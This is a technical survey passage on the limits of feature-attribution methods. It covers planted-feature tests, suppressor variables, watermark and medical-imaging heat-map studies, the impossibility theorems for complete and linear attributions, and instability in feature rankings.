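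When $r$ is above 0.5, the original image also carries information, and the correct share is no longer 100 per cent. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values of the network's accuracy to set a limit. Guessing gives 0.5, the artefact alone gives the full accuracy $p$, and the original content alone gives at most $r$. The artefact's share is then at least

$$\frac{\tfrac12\big[(p - 0.5) + (p - r)\big]}{p - 0.5} = \frac{2p - r - 0.5}{2p - 1},$$

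or $1.5 - r$ for a perfect network. If $r = 0.8$, for example, the artefact deserves at least 70 per cent. SHAP's scores for watermarks followed the expected decline as $r$ rose, and gradients did so only for the images that had the watermark. The other artefacts showed no such trend, even under SHAP.

They also tested attention weights as attributions for text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network reached 97 per cent accuracy, which is possible only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the attention in the first network. Their share of the attention averaged 10.3 per cent over eleven training runs.

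In a variation, only the articles in one half of each review indicated the label, while those in the other half were "a" or "the" at random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0 per cent of the attention on average, and the uninformative ones received 12.6 per cent. Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify from those words alone, did much better on the simpler task, but in this variation they still selected some of the uninformative articles.

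Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before using a method on a real model, developers plant a known feature, train a model that has to use it, and check that the method finds it. The AND, OR and XOR rules of Schwenke and Atzmueller serve the same purpose on artificial data, and there too the scores often ranked a needed input below an irrelevant one. Such a test can rule a method out for a particular kind of artefact, but a method that finds a watermark may still miss a change of hue.

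### Suppressor variables

A network may also have good reason to use a feature that says nothing about the label. Suppose the label $s$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $n$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The network sees

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n.$$

The sign of $x_1$ gives the right label 69 per cent of the time. $x_2$ is independent of the label, so alone it does no better than guessing. Together the two features predict the label perfectly, because $x_1 - x_2 = s$. The best model therefore gives $x_2$ a weight of $-1$ to cancel the noise in $x_1$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

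If $s = 1$ and $n = 2$, the input is $(3, 2)$, the output is 1 and the gradient is $(1, -1)$. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero all give $(3, -2)$, so the attribution to the uninformative feature $x_2$ is two thirds the size of the attribution to $x_1$. $x_2$ also gets a positive attribution when Shapley values divide up the accuracy instead of the output. Using both features raises the best possible accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent, and 35 of those points go to $x_1$ and 15 to $x_2$.

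*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Wilming and colleagues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. All of these attributions are wrong by that standard, but they describe the model correctly, because its output does change when $x_2$ changes. Suppose $x_1$ is a patient's blood sugar and $x_2$ is how much sugar the patient has just eaten. A hospital that stopped recording $x_2$ would get worse predictions, as the attributions suggest. But a scientist who took $x_2$ for a sign of the disease would be mistaken, and could not discover the mistake from the scores.

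### The watermark on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) provided the best-known example of heat maps revealing a spurious feature, one that a model should not rely on. They made LRP maps for a classifier of everyday photographs and grouped similar maps together. In pictures of horses, the maps highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was much more common in horse pictures than in other classes, so a network could recognise horses from the watermark alone. Grouping the maps makes it easier to notice and investigate a highlighted patch that recurs across images but is easy to overlook in one.

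Clark and colleagues asked whether the maps highlighted the watermark because the network had learned to rely on it. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 images of each. In the confounded version of the data, 80 per cent of the dog images and 20 per cent of the cat images had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each did, and in a third version, none did. The networks trained on the confounded version clearly used the watermark, because their AUROC (the probability of ranking a random dog above a random cat) fell from 0.92 on confounded images to 0.79 on balanced ones.

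They then compared the average attribution inside the watermarked area with the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 for images with a watermark and about 1 for images without, whatever data the network had trained on. It should have been much higher for the confounded networks if attributions reflected what the networks had learned. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the training data was confounded or balanced explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The highest ratios came from networks trained only on images without watermarks.

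Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend more on a feature's visual salience than on how informative it is. They found the same pattern when they brightened or darkened whole photographs of animals and vehicles. For four of the five methods, brighter images had more attribution in the lightness channel, whether or not lightness had helped predict the class in training. A simple edge detector behaved much like the attribution methods.

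This is strong evidence against the methods Clark and colleagues tested, but those methods were unusually likely to fail. Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and one version of LRP multiply by the input or by its difference from a baseline, and a watermark makes pixels brighter, which can increase their attributions. When they reversed the encoding so that dark pixels had high values, the ratio for watermarked images no longer rose under these three methods, and in most cases it fell. The other two, DeconvNet and the $\alpha\beta$ version of LRP, use modified backpropagation rules, which tend to reproduce the image. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which can hide a change of sign. They did not test plain gradients, Grad-CAM or LIME.

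The discovery by Lapuschkin and colleagues stands despite their results, since the watermark was unevenly distributed across classes and the heat maps led people to it. But the results make highlighting weaker evidence that a network relies on a feature. If a heat map highlights a watermark about equally often whether or not the network relies on it, the highlighting only suggests something to check. The evidence of reliance comes from counting how often the watermark appears in each class, then editing it out and running the network again. A team that checks every highlighted feature loses only time on the false leads, but it will still miss shortcuts that are not salient enough to be highlighted.

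Medical images pose the same problem, as networks have learned to rely on chest tubes and on the markers that portable X-ray machines leave in the picture. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), an expert graded 116 heat maps from a system that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. The expert found 54.3 per cent acceptable and gave 26.7 per cent the lowest grade, mostly because the bright area fell on pacemaker leads and other devices. The system may have been using these devices as a shortcut, which would fit with its severity ratings agreeing only slightly better than chance with a radiologist's. But pacemaker leads also have very high contrast, so the maps might highlight them even if the system ignored them. Removing the leads from the images and comparing the ratings would show whether the system relies on them.

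### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

A more common test in medicine compares heat maps with areas that radiologists have marked. It measures plausibility, not faithfulness, because if a network relied on a chest tube, a faithful map would highlight the tube instead of the marked area and fail the test. Hospitals can still use the test to check whether a heat map can show a doctor where the disease is.

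Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time* describes a study led by Rajpurkar, Lungren and Saporta, in which seven saliency methods did consistently worse than radiologists at locating ten common conditions on chest X-rays. Rajpurkar concluded that the saliency maps were not reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) reported a similar gap on 520 findings. They counted a hit when the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined. The hit rate was 57.5 per cent for a convolutional network, 38.1 per cent for a vision transformer, and 88.8 per cent for other radiologists asked to mark the most representative point. The result depended heavily on the condition. The convolutional network's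 maps hit an enlarged heart 96.4 per cent of the time on images from the hospital that supplied the training data, but hit thickening of the lung's lining only 5.3 per cent of the time on images from Vietnam.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, tend to do worse. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested several ways of making maps for such models on 643 marked findings, and none put more than 22 per cent of its attribution inside the marked area. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers clearly outperformed a shuffled comparison on every measure, so the test could detect a well-placed map. On another dataset, the attention of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, covered the correct box less than it covered boxes in the wrong place. *XBench* (2025) found reasonable results for large, well-defined conditions but much worse results for small or diffuse ones. A model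 can also answer correctly when its map is poorly placed. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026), four models correctly answered a question about metal hardware near the shoulder, although the maps for two of them were diffuse and only partly on the hardware.

A study of four vision-language models at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad shows that even a well-placed heat map may be weak evidence that a model located the disease from the image. According to the Russian news report *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heat maps"), the maps for typical cases were no more accurate than templates marking where the disease usually appears. Two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, did locate the disease from the image itself, but only in unusual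 cases. Localisation scores therefore need to be compared with those of such templates. The high hit rate for enlarged hearts, for instance, is less impressive because the heart is nearly always in the same place.

Two radiologists in the study also judged maps for 124 cases. MAIRA-2 had the best overlap with the marked areas, but the radiologists preferred MedGemma, according to The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see*. The researchers suggest that doctors may also want to see the area around an abnormality, to judge how far the disease extends. Localisation got worse when the researchers withheld the diagnosis, so the models may produce a diagnosis first and then place the heat map where that disease tends to be. Other radiologists may not share the preference for MedGemma, since only two took part, but it shows that overlap is an imperfect measure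 even of plausibility.

### Whether a map can warn of an error

Hospitals often display heat maps in the hope that a doctor will notice when the network looks in the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues tested a simple automatic version of this check. They trained both of their networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the findings that the networks reported were false alarms. For each one they computed

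$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}},$$

which is 1 for a map that is bright everywhere equally. If sensible maps go with correct findings, $E$ should be higher for true findings than for false alarms.

The table shows how often a correct finding by the convolutional network scored above a false alarm, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence is how far the network's score was above its threshold for reporting the finding.

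| Score | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map ($E$) | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Adding $E$ to a confidence-based detector did not meaningfully improve it at any hospital, and in Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse. At the training hospital, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at a given level of confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such findings were less likely to be wrong. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to a different mix of diseases, because within single diseases $E$ was close to chance at predicting errors in both places.

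In practice, confidence was more useful than $E$ for filtering out false alarms. In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of the convolutional network's reported findings were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half of the findings reduced this to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the highest $E$ reduced it only to 50.3 per cent.

The convolutional network's design explains part of this failure. Its final layer averages each feature map over all positions and adds the averages with fixed weights. Without Grad-CAM's final step of removing negative values, the sum of the map for a class is therefore proportional to the class score minus its bias. The map shows how the score is spread over the picture, but adds no information about the strength of the evidence beyond the score itself. The location of the highlighted area also does little to separate false alarms from true findings, because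 a confident false alarm usually comes from something inside the chest that resembles disease, as a true finding does.

The check tested here is very coarse. A map that is bright on the healthy lung gets the same $E$ as one that is equally bright on the diseased lung, though a radiologist would see the difference. Chapagai and colleagues did not study how doctors would use the maps, but they cite a randomised study of clinicians in which showing explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

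## Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some questions, attribution methods that are both complete and linear can be no more useful than guessing. One such question is how a model behaves near an input. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, and any new method that shares them will have the same limitation.

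### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the applicant asks whether a slightly higher income would raise their score. This is a question about recourse, meaning what a person could change to get a better outcome. Someone checking for a spurious feature similarly asks whether a small change in that feature changes the output at all.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat such questions as hypothesis tests. One hypothesis is that the output rises as the feature increases near $x$, and the other is that it falls. The user sees only the attributions $\phi(x, f)$ and answers "rises" with some probability $h(\phi(x, f))$. The test's sensitivity is the probability of a correct answer for the least favourable function that rises, and its specificity is the same for functions that fall:

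$$\text{Sens} = \inf_{f\ \text{rises}} h(\phi(x, f)), \qquad \text{Spec} = \inf_{f\ \text{falls}} \big[1 - h(\phi(x, f))\big].$$

A user who ignores the attributions and says "rises" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$, which add up to 1. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any way of reading its scores,

$$\text{Sens} + \text{Spec} \le 1.$$

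Completeness is defined as before, and a method is linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave one way near $x$ and another way farther away, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

### A proof with one feature

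When a model has a single feature $z$, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the whole difference in output between the baseline and the input. With baseline 0 and input 1, this difference is 1 for both $z$ and $\min(3z, 2 - z)$. But the first function is rising at the input, while the second peaks at 1.5 when $z = 0.5$ and is falling at the input. A user who sees the score 1 must answer "rises" with the same probability for both functions, so sensitivity and specificity cannot add up to more than 1.

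| Function | Near $z = 1$ | Complete attribution | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | rises | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(3z, 2 - z)$ | falls | 1 | $-1$ |
| $\min(1, 2z)$ | flat | 1 | 0 |
| $\max(-2z, 2z - 2)$ | rises | 0 | 2 |

The last two rows show the problem for spurious features. A feature with no local effect can have an attribution of 1, and one with a strong local effect can have an attribution of 0. Changing the function's value at the baseline would give any of these local shapes any attribution, so a very large score is no more reliable than a small one.

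Linearity extends the argument to models with many features that add up a separate function of each one, $f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$. Integrated Gradients gives feature $j$ a score of $g_j(x_j) - g_j(x'_j)$ regardless of the other features, so the one-feature argument applies to each feature. SHAP with marginal removal gives $g_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $g_j$ over the data, and the same construction works with that average in place of $g_j(x'_j)$. The proof does not cover SHAP with conditional removal, where a feature's score also depends on the functions of features correlated with it.

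Other researchers have misreported the result. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, say that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Integrated Gradients has both. The theorem is that a method with both properties may be unable to answer a question about local behaviour. In the first three rows of the table, the score of 1 correctly divides credit for the change from the baseline.

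### From the worst case to trained networks

A worst-case theorem shows only that the method fails on some functions. The preprint version, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), notes that neural networks easily satisfy the theorem's condition on the class of models. Networks can therefore represent these functions, but training might never produce them.

A simple random model shows how often an attribution can mislead when the function isn't chosen as a counterexample. Suppose the line from baseline to input is divided into equal pieces, and the function rises or falls by 1 on each piece with equal probability. The attribution is the sum of all the steps, but the local behaviour at the input depends only on the last one. With three pieces, the attribution has the wrong sign whenever the first two steps both oppose the last, which happens 25 per cent of the time. With five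 pieces, this happens 31 per cent of the time, and the rate approaches 50 per cent as the number of pieces grows, because the last step becomes a smaller part of the sum.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks and tested whether attributions could be used to answer questions about recourse and spurious features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often performed close to random guessing. These results are better evidence than the theorem of how the methods perform in practice, because nobody designed these networks to defeat them.

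How far the problem extends to other networks depends on how often their outputs change direction between the baseline and the input. Two hidden ReLU units are enough to produce such a change, since $\min(3z, 2 - z) = 3\max(0, z) - 4\max(0, z - 0.5)$ for non-negative $z$. Ordinary data can also call for one. If a model's risk score is lowest at a blood pressure of 120 and rises on both sides, a patient at 130 may have a lower score than a baseline of 90. Blood pressure then gets a negative attribution, although raising it further would raise the score. This reversal cannot happen in a model whose output never decreases as a feature increases, though the output may still be flat at the input.

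An attribution constrains the slope at the input only if the function is restricted in some way, and a limit on curvature is another restriction that works. If the second derivative never exceeds $M$ in absolute value between 0 and 1, the slope at the input differs from the average slope by at most $M/2$. An attribution of 1 then guarantees that the function is rising at the input when $M$ is below 2.

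*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that Bilodeau and colleagues assume complex functions with many linear pieces. It gives its own impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and calls this a bleaker picture. The contrast seems overstated, since Bilodeau and colleagues' result needs only two linear pieces in one dimension. The paper's positive result for attributions to groups of features is more useful. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, a score of 1 for the pair avoids the conflict between completeness and the two removal effects, but does not show what either feature does alone.

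### Why the gradient escapes, and how far

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. The gradient is correct by definition for an infinitesimal change, as the last column of the table shows, but recourse involves finite changes. For example, the function $\min(z, 2.02 - z)$ has a gradient of 1 at the input $z = 1$, yet raising $z$ to 1.25 lowers the output from 1 to 0.77, because the function turns at 1.01. If the curvature is bounded by $M$, a positive gradient $g$ guarantees a rise only for steps shorter than $2g/M$.

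Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalize this point in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if learning it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model might be. By this standard, gradients and counterfactual explanations (changed inputs that would lead to a different prediction) are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. SHAP and anchors (rules that list feature values sufficient for the prediction) are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

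The standard is demanding, because a gradient does give the function's true slope at the input. But it reveals almost nothing about the function elsewhere, which many users hope to learn from an explanation. Günther and colleagues also derive conditions under which explanations become informative, so their result is about what one must already know about the model. For example, someone who knows that the model is linear can reconstruct it, up to a constant, from one gradient.

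### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that once users have stated their question precisely, they evaluate the model repeatedly to answer it. The bank can answer the loan applicant's question without attributions by raising the income by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent, running the model each time and reading off the scores. This works where attributions fail because it measures the outputs the question is about, whereas completeness ties attributions to the output at a different input.

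The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Testing every combination of ten values per feature takes 10 runs for one feature, 1,000 for three, and $10^{20}$ for twenty. At a thousandth of a second per run, 1,000 runs take one second, but $10^{20}$ would take about three billion years. A guarantee about all values between the tested ones again requires a limit on how fast the function can change.

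Direct queries share a weakness with other removal methods, which is that they can test a model on unrealistic inputs. An applicant with a higher income but unchanged tax payments, for example, may be unlike anyone in the training data. The query still shows exactly what the model would do with those numbers. Queries are also little help to a user who doesn't know what to ask. Nobody would have tested the watermark in the horse photographs without first noticing it, and a heat map drew attention to it.

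### Building attributions from simple functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, respond by questioning the properties themselves. They prove that any complete and linear method that gives zero to ignored features equals gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. For smooth functions of $d$ features between 0 and 1, and methods whose scores do not jump when the function changes slightly, the size of the remainder is at most

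$$\tfrac12 L_x\,d\,M,$$

where $M$ is the largest curvature of the function and $L_x$ measures how strongly the attributions respond to changes in it. They conclude that these requirements are too restrictive, because very different-looking methods end up close to gradient times input and may inherit its faults. The bound supports this only for nearly linear models. For a photograph with 150,528 values it is about $75{,}000\,L_xM$, which leaves room for large differences between methods.

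Their alternative keeps linearity and drops the other requirements. It begins with functions simple enough that one can decide the attribution by inspection. With two features, these are functions that equal 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside. If $x_1$ lies within the rectangle's range for the first feature, that feature gets a score equal to the rectangle's length along the second. The reasoning is that when the rectangle spans nearly all values of $x_2$, the condition on $x_1$ does most of the work. Any continuous function is approximately a weighted sum of such rectangles, so linearity extends the scores to the whole model. As the rectangles shrink, the result becomes

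$$\phi(x, f) = \left(\int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy,\ \int_0^1 f(z, x_2)\,dz\right).$$

Each feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies evenly. A partial dependence plot, an older tool, shows these averages as a function of the feature's value. For the running example, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, the scores are $(1, 1)$.

This choice can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model does not use. For the model $f = x_1$ at $(1, 1)$, it gives $(1, 0.5)$, so $x_2$ gets half the score of $x_1$. It also does not solve the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified. With one feature, the score equals the output, so the rising and falling functions both get 1 again.

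Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that every linear method whose scores vary continuously with the function is an integral of the model's output against fixed positive and negative weights. With a weight of $+1$ on the input with a slightly higher income and $-1$ on the actual input, the attribution for income is the exact change that the loan applicant asked about, which two direct queries to the model would also give. A designer can therefore escape the impossibility by choosing weights to suit the question, but the score is then no longer suited to general use. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also derive formulas for deep ReLU networks and try to choose attributions that optimise an evaluation score. These attributions are only as good as the evaluation, and deletion tests often favour different methods depending on what replaces the deleted features.

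### Rankings of correlated features

Caraker and colleagues claim an impossibility result about a set of models rather than a single one. They ask for a ranking of features by overall importance that is faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ the higher score. A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the requirement that attributions add up to a difference in output.

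The argument starts from the Rashomon property, meaning that for any two features in a correlated group, one model ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal in the data, the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ are such a pair. Suppose a complete ranking puts $x_1$ above $x_2$. Stability requires the same order for $g$, but faithfulness to $g$ requires the opposite. Putting $x_2$ first fails for $f$ in the same way, so no ranking is faithful, stable and complete.

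The four-line proof is valid, but its premise already contains most of the conclusion, since a single ranking cannot be faithful to two models that depend on different features. The substantive claim is that training produces such pairs of models. Caraker and colleagues argue that a random training procedure with no built-in preference for either feature must produce them whenever the features are correlated. However, their proof needs each feature to be equally likely to rank above the other, which follows only if the two are interchangeable in the data. They also admit that the step ruling out exact ties is informal.

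Their experiments show that correlation alone doesn't make a ranking arbitrary. In a dataset of tumour measurements, the perimeter and area of the largest cells had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order reversed in 48 per cent of comparisons between retrained models. In a set of consumer loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and no correlated pair in the loan data was unstable.

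Caraker and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. The formalization has 305 theorems and lemmas, many of them short, and 16 axioms. The central theorem uses none of the axioms and assumes only the Rashomon property. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from that property, though this was never in much doubt. It cannot confirm that trained models have the property.

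The same limit affects the numerical results, which do rely on axioms about how boosted trees divide their splits between correlated features. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula derived from these axioms predicts that trees will use the favoured feature 5.26 times as often as the other. The measured ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth three. Formalisation still helped by exposing two inconsistencies in an earlier version of the axioms. The paper is a May 2026 preprint by three independent researchers. Readers can check its central proof themselves, but its broader claims need outside review.

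The theorem also concerns only the order of the features, which can exaggerate how much two explanations disagree. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.98. At $(1, 1)$, the marginal Shapley values are $(1, 0)$ for the model $x_1$ and $(0, 1)$ for the model $x_2$. The conditional Shapley values are $(0.51, 0.49)$ and $(0.49, 0.51)$. Caraker and colleagues are right that conditional removal does not make the order stable when two features have equal effects, but here each feature's conditional score differs by only 0.02 between the models.

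Their remedy, DASH, averages the absolute SHAP scores of many separately trained models and reports a tie where features are interchangeable. They recommend at least 25 models, which brought reversals below 1 per cent on artificial data. For the two tumour measurements, the reversal rate was still 29.8 per cent with 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so there may have been no second group to compare with the first.

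As Caraker and colleagues acknowledge, the average describes what models of this kind tend to use rather than what any particular model uses. In their simulation of loan decisions, 43.2 per cent of refused applicants would get a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender consulted. DASH gave each applicant a stable answer. But if the lender's model relied on salary alone, an averaged explanation that ranked salary and bonus equally would be wrong about why that model refused the loan.
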